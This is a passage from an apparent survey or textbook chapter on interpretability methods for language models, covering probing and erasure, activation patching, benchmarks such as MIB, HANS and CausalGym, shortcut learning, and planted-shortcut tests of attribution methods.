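Information can also become less important to a model's predictions during training while remaining just as readable. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed two Pythia models through 143,000 training steps. They measured how much of the gradient of the training loss fell on the directions that probes used, compared with directions from a control task. In the larger model, this share peaked for parts of speech within roughly the first thousand steps and then declined, while the probes kept their accuracy. The model's predictions had therefore become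 relatively less sensitive to those directions. This is weaker evidence than an erasure would provide, because a gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes.

### Erasing too much or too little

The random comparison is only as reliable as the erasure method. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiment with INLP and two alternatives. Mean projection removes the difference between the average vector of the words that have a label and the average vector of all other words. It needs one direction per label, so it removed 41 directions for grammatical relations, while INLP removed 779 in the same experiment. LEACE also removes few directions, and it has been proven to prevent any linear probe from recovering the property afterwards.

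In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of words BERT predicted correctly after the property was removed, and the second is the percentage after random removal.

| Method | Grammatical relation | 45 parts of speech | 12 parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

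With INLP, random removal did more harm than targeted erasure for two of the three properties, so those results were no evidence that BERT used those two. With the newer methods, random removal did hardly any harm, and targeted erasure always did more. These results support Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that BERT uses these properties, with better evidence than they had.

The size of the effect depends on the erasure method. Erasing grammatical relations lowered BERT's accuracy by 85 percentage points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. The drop in accuracy therefore cannot measure how much BERT depends on a property. INLP, the older method, is still popular. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 125 papers since 2024 that cite it without mentioning either alternative.

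Linear erasure can also remove too little. When Elazar and colleagues erased information about the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The later layers had evidently recovered the parts of speech from information that a linear probe could not detect.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both faults. Their sentences resemble "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where BERT has to prefer "locks" to "lock". An intervention should change the number of the subject, "boy", and leave the number of "keys" alone. Separate probes, trained on other data, check the altered state:

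- Completeness is 1 if the probe for the subject gives exactly the intended answer. After a reversal it should be certain of "plural", and after an erasure it should be undecided.
- Selectivity is 1 if the probe for the other noun gives the same answer as before.
- Reliability is their harmonic mean, 2CS / (C + S), which is low if either of them is low.

The table shows the results in BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

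| Method | Effect on the subject's number | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Reverses it | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Reverses it, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Erases it | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases it | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, so their results differ because AlterRep reverses grammatical number while INLP erases it. Without intervention, BERT chose the right verb 98.6% of the time. In most settings, AlterRep made it choose the wrong one almost every time. Nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12.

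Canby and colleagues offer a plausible reason why erasure scores low. Reversing a noun's number produces a state that corresponds to a real sentence, with "boys" in place of "boy". Erasing the number produces a state that matches no possible input, because every English noun has a number, and the probes used to check the result were not trained on anything like it. Some of the apparent incompleteness may therefore be the probes' error.

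Another limit of completeness is that it measures what a probe can recover, which may be more than the model can. If we erased the first coordinate of the two-coordinate network, a checking probe would still find the number in the second. The intervention would therefore get a low completeness score, even though the network had lost all access to the number.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same scores to test a new method, HDMI, on two current models, Llama 3 8B and Pythia-70m. HDMI had perfect completeness, and better reliability than the other methods tested on all but one set of sentences.

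### Patching one sentence into another

Activation patching avoids the problem of states without a number by copying a state from another sentence. It sets one component of the model to the value that the component would have on a different, counterfactual input. For the sentence about the keys, a researcher would do the following:

1. Run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and record m, the score of "are" minus the score of "is".
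2. Run it on "The key to the cabinet" and store the value of every component. The sentences have the same number of words and differ only in the number of the subject.
3. Run the first sentence again, but replace one component, such as the vector at "keys" after the second layer, with its stored value.
4. Let the model finish its computation and record m again.

Suppose m is 3 for the plural sentence, −2 for the singular one, and 0 after the patch. The patch moved m by 3 of the 5 points that separate the two sentences, so its effect is 60%.

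Repeating this for every layer and position produces a map of where patching has an effect. Before the first layer, only a patch at "keys" can have an effect, since the other words are identical in the two sentences. After the last layer, only a patch at "cabinet" can, because the model computes its prediction from the final token. The effect moves from "keys" to "cabinet" in the layers where attention transfers the grammatical number between them.

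The counterfactual sentence determines which components patching finds. If it were "The keys to the cabinets", patching would find the components that respond to the nearer noun. An unrelated sentence would change so much at once that we would learn little about grammatical number.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that amnesic probing tests the effect of removing information, while patching tests whether information is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Both methods would correctly identify which coordinate the two-coordinate network uses. In patching, copying the second coordinate from a singular sentence gives the state (1, −1) and leaves the probability of "are" at 0.98. Copying the first gives (−1, 1) and lowers the probability to 0.02.

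### Readable directions and effective ones

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared what a probe can decode from Gemma-2-9B with what affects the model's answers. The model was instructed to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly to factual statements. A linear probe on one layer separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. Tiwari and colleagues split the layer's state into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder and ranked them twice, once by their alignment with the probe's direction and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in them. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

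They then removed groups of features and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing equally large groups that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the removals had not simply broken it. Removing the probe-only features affected the probe's output more than removing the shared ones did, as we would expect if the probe uses those features and the model mostly does not.

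The gap was smaller in a stricter test, in which Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the data and removed them on the other half. Removing the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, and removing the probe-only ones flipped 8.5%. The probe had still found a direction that affects the answers, since removing the whole direction flipped 18.1% of them. Removing 16 features chosen for both their alignment with the probe and how strongly they were active flipped 17.6%. The probe's weights alone are not enough to identify which features cause the answers. The flips also do not identify a mechanism for lying, since 86 of 90 went from "True" to "False" and accuracy fell. These results come from one layer of one model.

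Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study, *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, with four models and five kinds of hierarchy. One hierarchy, for example, places Tokyo in Japan and Japan in Eastern Asia. For each category, they derived a direction in the model's internal state. The decoding score is the share of items for which the directions identify the right category. For the steering score, they used the directions to change the state. For example, given "Paris is part of", they subtracted the direction for France and added the one for Germany at every layer, and counted a success if the model then preferred "Germany" to "France".

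| Model | Decoding, average of five hierarchies | Steering, average | Steering, lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.14–0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.12–0.65 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.19–0.55 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.12–0.55 |

The models have similar decoding scores but quite different steering scores. For living things, Qwen3 14B scored 0.80 on decoding and 0.12 on steering. Steering hardly worked for research topics in any model. Neither score is an artefact of the method, because decoding fell below 0.02 when Sakata and colleagues shuffled the categories, and random directions of the same size almost never steered Llama 3.1 8B.

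A low steering score is still ambiguous because Qwen3 14B may not use these directions, or it may use the same information in a nonlinear form that adding a vector does not change properly. When steering works, its effects can extend to related facts. After an edit moved the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, Llama 3.1 8B also preferred Northern Africa to Western Asia and Africa to Asia, although nobody had edited those relations.

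Intervening on a decodable property can also have a large effect on a model's output. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) found directions for the output language in seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. In Qwen 3.5-2B, pushing layer 18 towards Chinese produced text that was 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for a random push of the same size. But the layers where this worked depended on the model, the pair of languages and which way the language was switched. In Qwen 3.5-2B, switching from English to Chinese worked best in layers 17 to 23, while switching back worked over a much wider range. Naming one layer as the place where the model stores its output language would therefore be misleading.

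### How a location can mislead

In 2023, Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal, Been Kim and Asma Ghandeharioun found that tracing a fact to a particular layer of a model is almost no help in choosing which layer to edit, although one would expect the best place to edit a fact to be where the model stores it. Earlier researchers had traced facts by corrupting a model's input and restoring one internal state at a time to see which restored the answer. Hase and colleagues compared tracing results with how well edits worked at different layers. Tracing may still correctly identify where the information passes. But an edit can override a fact at a point where the model did not store it, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the fact is stored.

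Redundancy can hide a component's role. Suppose the two-coordinate network used the second coordinate whenever the first was zero. Erasing either coordinate alone would then leave every prediction unchanged, and a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Kevin Wang and colleagues found similar redundancy in how GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Some attention heads copy the right name to the output, and backup heads take over when researchers switch off the main ones.

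Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that patching can also make an unused direction look important. Another version of the two-coordinate network shows how. The first coordinate now holds the subject's grammatical number but does not affect the output. The second would affect the output, but it is zero for every ordinary sentence, and the model chooses its verb by some other route. The state is (1, 0) for plural subjects and (−1, 0) for singular ones.

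Suppose we now patch only along the diagonal direction u = (1, 1)/√2, from a plural sentence into a singular one. The two states differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along u is (1, 1). Adding it to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The output shifts towards "are" only because the second coordinate is no longer zero, which activates a path that the model never uses. This makes the diagonal appear to carry grammatical number, although copying the entire state would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged.

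Comparing the patch with a patch of the whole state would expose this case. Researchers disagree about how often it happens in practice. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the definition of an illusion in Makelov's paper also covers explanations most researchers would accept, and that the examples in real models came from how the directions were trained and evaluated.

### Comparing the methods of localisation

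Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, test many of these methods on the same tasks and models. One part of the benchmark concerns circuits, the sets of components and connections that carry out a task. To score a circuit C, they replace everything outside it with values from a counterfactual input and compute

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

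where m is the difference between the scores of two competing answers, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference. Each method proposes circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and its result is the average distance between f and 1 across these sizes. Lower is better. The table gives results for the sentences about Mary and John.

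| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow |
| Estimating the effect of each patch from one gradient | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| The same, with gradients from several steps between the two inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Similarity between one component's output and the next one's input, without intervention | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

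The method without intervention was much worse than the gradient estimates, and on Llama it was worse than chance. This fits the evidence that observation alone is a poor guide to what information a model uses. However, the scoring favours methods that resemble it. Mueller and colleagues note that circuits found with counterfactual values did better partly because the test also replaces values with counterfactual ones.

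More surprisingly, exact patching did worse than its own approximation on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it is slow. They also point out that it tests each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once. But the gradient estimates also treat connections separately, so this cannot fully explain the gap.

The other part of the benchmark tests whether a place in the model holds a particular variable from a proposed algorithm. For addition, one variable is the carried 1. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry, but 30 + 47 does not. If certain features hold the carry, copying them from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

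The best method overall was distributed alignment search, which uses the proposed algorithm to train a set of directions. On easy science questions with four options, it scored 76% at locating the variable for the right answer's position, averaged over Gemma's layers. A selection of ordinary dimensions scored 63%, and a selection of sparse autoencoder features scored 54%. The sparse autoencoder features, which researchers designed to be readable, were thus no better than ordinary dimensions for locating this variable. The ranking depends partly on the averaging. For another variable, the answer itself, ordinary dimensions scored 99% in their best layer and the trained directions 94%.

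No method located the carry well. The best layer scored 65% for Llama and 44% for Gemma. The methods may have missed the carry, or the models may not use it to add. The latter is quite possible, since Claude adds 36 and 59 without the schoolbook carry. The score does not show which is true, because it depends on both how well the method works and whether the model uses the proposed algorithm.

Other teams have since improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods helped to find circuits, as did leaving out components with unstable effects. For variables, the gains came from nonlinear maps between the model's state and the proposed features. Hewitt and Liang's worry about large probes applies to these maps too, since a flexible enough map may construct the variable instead of finding it. The test is harder to pass than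 a probe's, because the features must change the model's answers in the predicted way, not just match a label. But a diagonal patch like the one above would also pass, so researchers who report a high score for a nonlinear map should check that the model uses the same path without intervention.

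## Controlled inputs and the reasons behind correct answers

An intervention can confirm that a direction in a model's internal state controls the choice between "is" and "are" without showing which feature of the input determines the value along that direction. The direction could encode the grammatical number of the subject, the first noun or the most recent noun, and in many sentences these are all the same. To find out which one it encodes, researchers need the input analysis that El Zini and Awad call for.

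Researchers usually write inputs on which rival rules give different answers. They start from minimal pairs such as "The key to the cabinets" and "The keys to the cabinets". Only the subject changes, so it must be the cause of any change in the verb. They then change the distractor, the noun between subject and verb, and check that the verb stays the same. The table shows which verb each of four rules predicts.

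| Opening | Agree with the subject | Agree with the nearest noun | Agree with the first noun | Always plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinets | are | are | are | are |
| The keys to the cabinet | are | is | are | are |
| The key to the cabinet | is | is | is | are |
| The key to the cabinets | is | are | is | are |
| Beside the cabinets, the key | is | is | are | are |

A correct verb after "The keys to the cabinets" gives no evidence about which of these rules a model follows. A correct verb after "The key to the cabinets" excludes the nearest-noun rule and the plural rule, but only a correct verb after the last opening excludes the first-noun rule. A model that gets all five right follows none of the three cruder rules, though it may follow another rule that nobody has thought of.

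### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The best-known test of this kind concerns natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models did well on MNLI, a large crowdsourced collection of these sentence pairs, by using three shortcuts. In MNLI's training data, 2,158 examples support the broadest shortcut and only 261 contradict it.

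For each of three shortcuts, the HANS test set has five templates on which the shortcut gives the right answer and five on which it fails. Each of the 30 templates has 1,000 examples. The last two columns show how often BERT, trained on MNLI, answered correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

| Shortcut: the premise implies | Example where it fails | BERT where it works | BERT where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
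| any sentence made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| any complete unit in its parse tree | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

BERT's 84% score on MNLI's own test set did not reveal this weakness. The three older models in the study got between 1% and 11% right on examples where the shortcuts fail. Crowd workers found HANS harder than MNLI and got 76% right, but they did about equally well whether or not the premise implied the hypothesis. The difficulty of the sentences therefore does not explain why the models made far more errors on one kind of example than the other.

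BERT always wrongly predicted that "The doctor saw the lawyer" implies "The lawyer saw the doctor". Yet earlier work had found that the same version of BERT was good at subject-verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues think that BERT had this information but that training on MNLI did not lead it to use it for inference.

The results are consistent with the shortcuts but don't prove that BERT followed exactly these rules. It correctly rejected 39% of examples such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not imply "The actor saw the doctor", so it must have made some exceptions. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT's score on HANS rose to nearly 100%. But when the added examples left out passive sentences where the implication holds, BERT got all sentences of that type wrong. It had probably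 learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise never implies the hypothesis.

### Shortcuts in newer models

*UNMASK* (2026) reports that a BERT model trained in the same way scored 84.6% on MNLI but only 9.5% on the HANS examples where the words shared by the two sentences suggest the wrong answer.

Large language models can attempt the task from a prompt alone. A model with 530 billion parameters scored 51.6% on HANS without examples in its prompt and 73.2% with several, according to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022). *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, which did poorly without examples and much better with even one. These overall scores are hard to interpret because a model that always used the shortcuts would get about 50%, as would one that guessed. Examples in the prompt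 may also reveal how the test works, much as the extra training data did for BERT.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, examined eight current language models by deleting all the nouns from inference problems. To compare models of different ability, they calculated how much of its advantage over guessing each model kept:

R = 100 × (score without nouns − chance) / (score on full text − chance)

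The seven models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of their advantage on MNLI. On ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models, they kept only 14% to 29%. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept similar shares on both (43% and 38%), but that result comes from only 400 items per task.

The models might have memorised MNLI, which is old and widely copied, or they might have used clues that remain after the nouns are deleted. One such clue is "never" in "You have never outwitted me", since negative words in MNLI often signal a contradiction. To find out which, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis collected 368 new items based on text written after 1 September 2026. With the nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on new items in MNLI's style than on new items written without its clues. When they removed function words such as "not" instead, the advantage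 reversed. This is good evidence that the models used shortcuts rather than memorised answers. It shows that the clues are enough when the nouns are missing, but a model might still use better evidence when it has the whole sentence.

Other researchers look for shortcuts in the solutions that models write. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) counted correct answers to science problems that models had reached by guessing, numerical search or similar shortcuts instead of the reasoning the problem should test. These made up 8.2% to 44.1% of correct answers, depending on the model. Their automatic judge agreed with experts on about 75% of 300 solutions. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts had found, and the published figures imply that the experts had accepted about a third of the solutions it flagged.

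Some of these shortcuts are sound arguments, and are "wrong" only because the examiner wanted a different method. In one problem, the task is to find six consecutive primes with a given product. A model estimated their size, tested nearby numbers and found six that fit. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory. But the matching product proves the answer, because a number has only one factorisation into primes.

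In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026), 50% to 69% of the correct answers from three small models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, came with flawed written reasoning. These figures measure only the written reasoning, which may differ from the computation that produced the answer. For example, Claude's explanation of how it adds numbers differs from how it computes the sum.

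### Agreement in nonsensical sentences

A model can choose the right verb form by using meaning instead of grammar. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", it could rely on the fact that dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) removed such clues by replacing each noun, verb, adjective and adverb with a random word of the same grammatical form. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", and the model still had to prefer "finds" to "find".

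They tested LSTMs trained only to predict the next word, and asked Italian speakers to do the same task. The two words that had to agree had at least three other words between them.

| | Real sentences | Nonsensical sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Italian speakers | 94.5% | 88.4% |
| LSTM, Italian | 92.1% | 85.5% |
| LSTM, Russian | 96.1% | 88.8% |
| LSTM, Hebrew | 94.7% | 80.8% |
| LSTM, English | 81.0% | 74.1% |
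| Counts of sequences up to five words long, Italian | 63.9% | 52.8% |

The LSTMs were less accurate on nonsense sentences, but so were people, and by a similar amount in Italian. Distractors with the opposite grammatical number also made both less accurate. The model that relied only on common word sequences did little better than chance on nonsense sentences, so those sequences cannot explain the LSTMs' results. The English figures come from only 41 real sentences and their nonsensical variants.

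El Zini and Awad wrongly call this study subjective. Its Italian speakers saw a sentence up to the missing word and chose between the word's singular and plural forms, and Gulordava and colleagues scored people and networks against the same answers. The speakers did not rate explanations or give opinions about the network.

The answer key is not perfect, though. One nonsensical phrase can mean either "truly pedestrian orchard of rules" or "orchard of truly pedestrian rules", and Italian marks the difference on the adjective. The key accepts only the first reading, but the speakers and the network both preferred the second. This flaw affects a few items and does not make the comparison subjective. El Zini and Awad's other objection does apply, because the scores make several shallow explanations unlikely but do not show where the network stores the number or how it retrieves it.

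### BLiMP and what models get right

BLiMP applies minimal pairs to many other parts of English grammar. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, adapted the program that generates BLiMP's sentences. The program fills templates for particular structures with words from a large vocabulary. A template for our example might be "The [noun] to the [plural noun] [verb] old", with "is" in one sentence of the pair and "are" in the other. The two sentences may still differ in token count, which affects their probability, so Kumon and Yanaka used only BLiMP pairs of equal length in their test.

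Graichen and colleagues collected BLiMP results from 25 papers. All but eight of the 368 scores for individual categories were above the baseline. In seven of eleven categories, the best model matched or exceeded human performance. The median score was above 85% for every kind of agreement, but below 75% for categories that depend more on meaning, such as quantifiers and the conditions that allow words like "any" and "ever". Models that did well in one category generally did well in the others.

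A further analysis covered 1,557 accuracy scores from other tests, in 113 languages. Accuracy was about 7 percentage points higher for each step up a scale of how much digital data and software a language has. Agreement was again easier than average, but the results varied more, and 77% of the agreement scores came from one study.

BLiMP includes only contrasts that fit into a pair of sentences. Readers can also overestimate what a category covers from its name. Several models match people on ellipsis, for example, but BLiMP tests only certain omissions within noun phrases, and the errors there may be easy to spot. High scores also do not show how a model reached its answers. Agarwal and colleagues found that scores hardly correlate with how well a probe recovers parse trees.

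### Following the state word by word

A list of correct and incorrect answers doesn't show how a model gets from input to output. Hou and colleagues tried to describe this process for recurrent networks, which update an internal state after each word. They represented it as a finite-state machine, in which each state is a cluster of similar internal states and each arrow shows which word moves the network from one cluster to another.

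For a network that chooses verbs, the path for our example might look like this:

| Word read | State of a machine that tracks the subject | State of a machine that tracks the nearest noun |
|---|---|---|
| The | no noun yet | no noun yet |
| keys | plural subject | plural |
| to | plural subject, phrase open | plural |
| cabinet | plural subject, phrase complete | singular |
| Next verb | are | is |

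The two machines differ at "cabinet", so a reader could see which rule the network follows and which word leads to an error.

The quality of the diagram depends on the clusters. With too few, states that lead to different verbs are grouped together, and with too many, the diagram is unreadable. Researchers also need to test the machine on new sequences, because its arrows come only from the sequences they have already tried. The method is harder to apply to transformers, which keep a separate vector for every token and can use all the earlier ones, so no single state passes from word to word.

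### Different mechanisms with the same answers

However many inputs we test, more than one mechanism could have produced the answers. Suppose a model gets every verb right in a million test sentences, none with more than 30 words between subject and verb. The model might always make the verb agree with the subject. It might instead use the nearest noun whenever the subject is more than 30 words back, or it might have stored a list of the million answers. More tests can rule out some of these alternatives, but no finite set can rule out every one.

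*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) found that models with similar scores on ordinary test data generalised very differently to HANS, a harder test. The BERT results in UNMASK show a similar pattern, with a reported spread of ±0.19 points on MNLI and ±9.78 on examples where shared words mislead. The MNLI score therefore could not show which version of BERT had most thoroughly learned the shortcut of relying on shared words.

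Controlled inputs are most useful when a researcher has in mind specific competing explanations for a model's correct answers. Interventions on the model can then test whether it contains the mechanism inferred from its answers.

### Minimal pairs with interventions

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) combines the two methods in a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks. Both sides of each pair must be grammatical, because each supplies a normal internal state, whereas BLiMP pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one. For example, "The author near the senators" should lead to "is", and "The authors near the senators" should lead to "are". The distractor, "senators", is the same in both, so it cannot cause the difference.

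The experimenter runs the model on the singular sentence and replaces its state along one direction with the value from the plural sentence. If p is the probability before the change and p′ the probability after it, the effect is

log [ (p(is) / p(are)) × (p′(are) / p′(is)) ]

The result is zero if nothing changes. If "is" falls from 0.6 to 0.1 while "are" rises from 0.1 to 0.6, it is log 36, or about 3.6.

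In Pythia-1b, directions from distributed alignment search, which trains them to change the model's output, had an average effect of 10.74, compared with 3.66 for directions from linear probes and 0.03 for random directions. But distributed alignment search can also make a model produce arbitrary words unrelated to the grammar. After Arora and colleagues adjusted for this with a control task, the probes scored higher, at 4.24 to 3.34. The large unadjusted effect partly reflected the method's ability to impose new behaviour on the model.

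Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, used pairs from CausalGym to trace verb number through Gemma 2B. By patching one component at a time, they found that information about the subject reaches the last token mainly in layer 13, where attention head 7 writes the subject's number along a single direction. A neuron in the same layer reads this signal. The neuron promotes plural verbs such as "are" and "were" when its value is positive, and singular verbs such as "is" and "has" when it is negative.

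The same head and neuron matter in Spanish. Adding the English direction makes the predicted Spanish verb plural, and subtracting it makes the verb singular. The other words the model considered likely stayed mostly the same, so the intervention had not simply disrupted the model. Two related models have a similar head, although in one of them, Gemma 2 2B, the English direction completely reversed the number of the Spanish verb only for plural subjects.

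This account includes a location, an intervention and a path from a word in the input to the verb, but it does not establish how the model identifies the subject. In the type of sentence Ferrando and Costa-jussà used, the subject is also the first noun, so head 7 would behave the same way if it carried the number of the first noun rather than that of the subject. Distinguishing the two requires repeating the experiment with openings such as "Beside the cabinets, the key", where the first noun is not the subject. The study also covers only two languages and one family of models. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) extends the search to five families and many more languages, but it removes examples where the model chose the wrong verb form, so its design is suited to explaining correct agreement, not errors.

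Kumon and Yanaka tested whether a mechanism works beyond the sentences in which they found it. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", the word "who" stands for the person liked, so the sentence can end after "liked". If "that" replaces "who", the sentence needs another word, such as "her". They built sentence pairs for seven constructions with this kind of gap and patched Pythia 1B. Three attention heads mattered in all seven. For eight constructions that govern "any" and "ever", they found no such shared mechanism.

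They then amplified the three heads and ran the model on BLiMP. Accuracy on sentences with gaps improved or stayed the same in nearly all cases. Subject-verb agreement also improved, but only where a phrase or clause with a distractor came between subject and verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet". Accuracy on HANS rose too. The heads therefore seem to help the model connect words across intervening material in general, which is a broader role than the minimal pairs alone would have suggested.

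Kumon and Yanaka also repeated the analysis with distributed alignment search. The directions it found did not generalize to sentences with new words and templates, while the patching results stayed consistent.

### Scoring the mechanism as well as the answer

If a model can be right for the wrong reason, a benchmark could grade the reason as well as the answer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) propose specifying rules that any sound method for a task must satisfy, then checking whether the model's internal computation follows them. They trained two copies of a small model to turn English requests into database queries. For the request "Pull up url from safekeeping copy", the correct query selects "website" from "backup", names that appear only in the schema, the description of the database. Only one copy saw the schema during training.

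The test used 100 pairs of prompts, changed a name in the schema for each pair, and applied three rules. The model's preference between the two names must change by a set amount. Patching one layer at that name must undo at least 90% of the change. That layer must also be the one that works most often across the examples.

| | Trained without the schema | Trained with the schema |
|---|---|---|
| Correct names, tested as trained | 93.5% | 99.1% |
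| Whole query correct, tested as trained | 72.1% | 94.0% |
| Whole query correct, schema in the prompt | 10.4% | 94.0% |
| Passed all three rules | 59% | 76% |

Habibi and colleagues argue that the rules separate the models better than accuracy does, by 17 points compared with about 5. This is true only when accuracy is measured on names. Accuracy on whole queries separates the models by 22 points, and by 84 when both receive the schema, although the unfamiliar prompt may account for some of the 84-point gap. The model that had never seen a schema in training also passed the rules on 59% of examples, possibly because the first rule, as they define it, accepts even a shift away from the correct name.

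The proposal suits tasks with a clear intended method, and Habibi and colleagues do not claim that it would work for open-ended writing. They also acknowledge that the thresholds need better calibration, which would require control tasks whose mechanism researchers already know.

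## Tests on models whose mechanism is known

Experimenters can check an explanation method against known facts about a model's mechanism in two ways. They can train a model to follow a known rule and check whether the method recovers that rule. They can also use a null model, which lacks the mechanism in question, and check whether the method reports that mechanism anyway. The null model is usually a network with random weights. For the sentence about the keys, we might train one network to make the verb agree with the first noun and leave another network untrained. A method that reported that either network makes the verb agree with the subject would be wrong, even though that explanation sounds sensible.

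### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted rules in models that classify film reviews by sentiment and online comments by toxicity. They invented a token for each label, inserted these tokens into copies of real texts, and gave each copy the label that the rule prescribed. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- Single token: the invented token always determines the label.
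- Token in context: it determines the label only if another special token is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: both invented tokens are in the text, and the one that comes first determines the label.

Bastings and colleagues then checked that the models relied on the shortcut. They built test texts in which only the shortcut predicted the label. Models trained with the shortcut classified at least 99.7% of these texts correctly, while models trained only on the original data classified 50% correctly.

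A faithful attribution should therefore rank the special tokens highest. The table shows the share of these tokens that each method ranked first for one-token shortcuts, or in the top two for two-token shortcuts. The texts are sentences from SST-2.

| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single token | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
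| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Average of the gradient's components | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, starting from a placeholder token | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

When the shortcut had two tokens, the length of the gradient was the best method for BERT and one of the worst for the LSTM. Gradient × input did far better on the LSTM than on BERT. A perfect score on the simplest shortcut also did not guarantee success on a harder one. On IMDb's longer reviews, gradient × input always found the single token for the LSTM, but its precision fell to 0.35 for the token in context.

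The first two rows use the same gradient and differ only in how they reduce a vector to one number. Bastings and colleagues think this difference explains why another team, which averaged the components, found planted single tokens only 12% to 13% of the time. Each result comes from one training run, so small gaps in the table may be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 0.99 to 0.41.

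Perfect precision does not reveal the rule the model follows. If the rule depends on the order of two tokens, an attribution that ranks both at the top has perfect precision, but the heat map does not show that their order matters.

### An answer key derived from the task

Planting a shortcut requires training a new model. In *QUACKIE*, Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) looked for a reference explanation that would work for existing models. They took two models that predict whether a text contains the answer to a question, and kept the cases where a model correctly predicted that it does. The reference explanation is the sentence that contains the answer, since removing it makes the question unanswerable.

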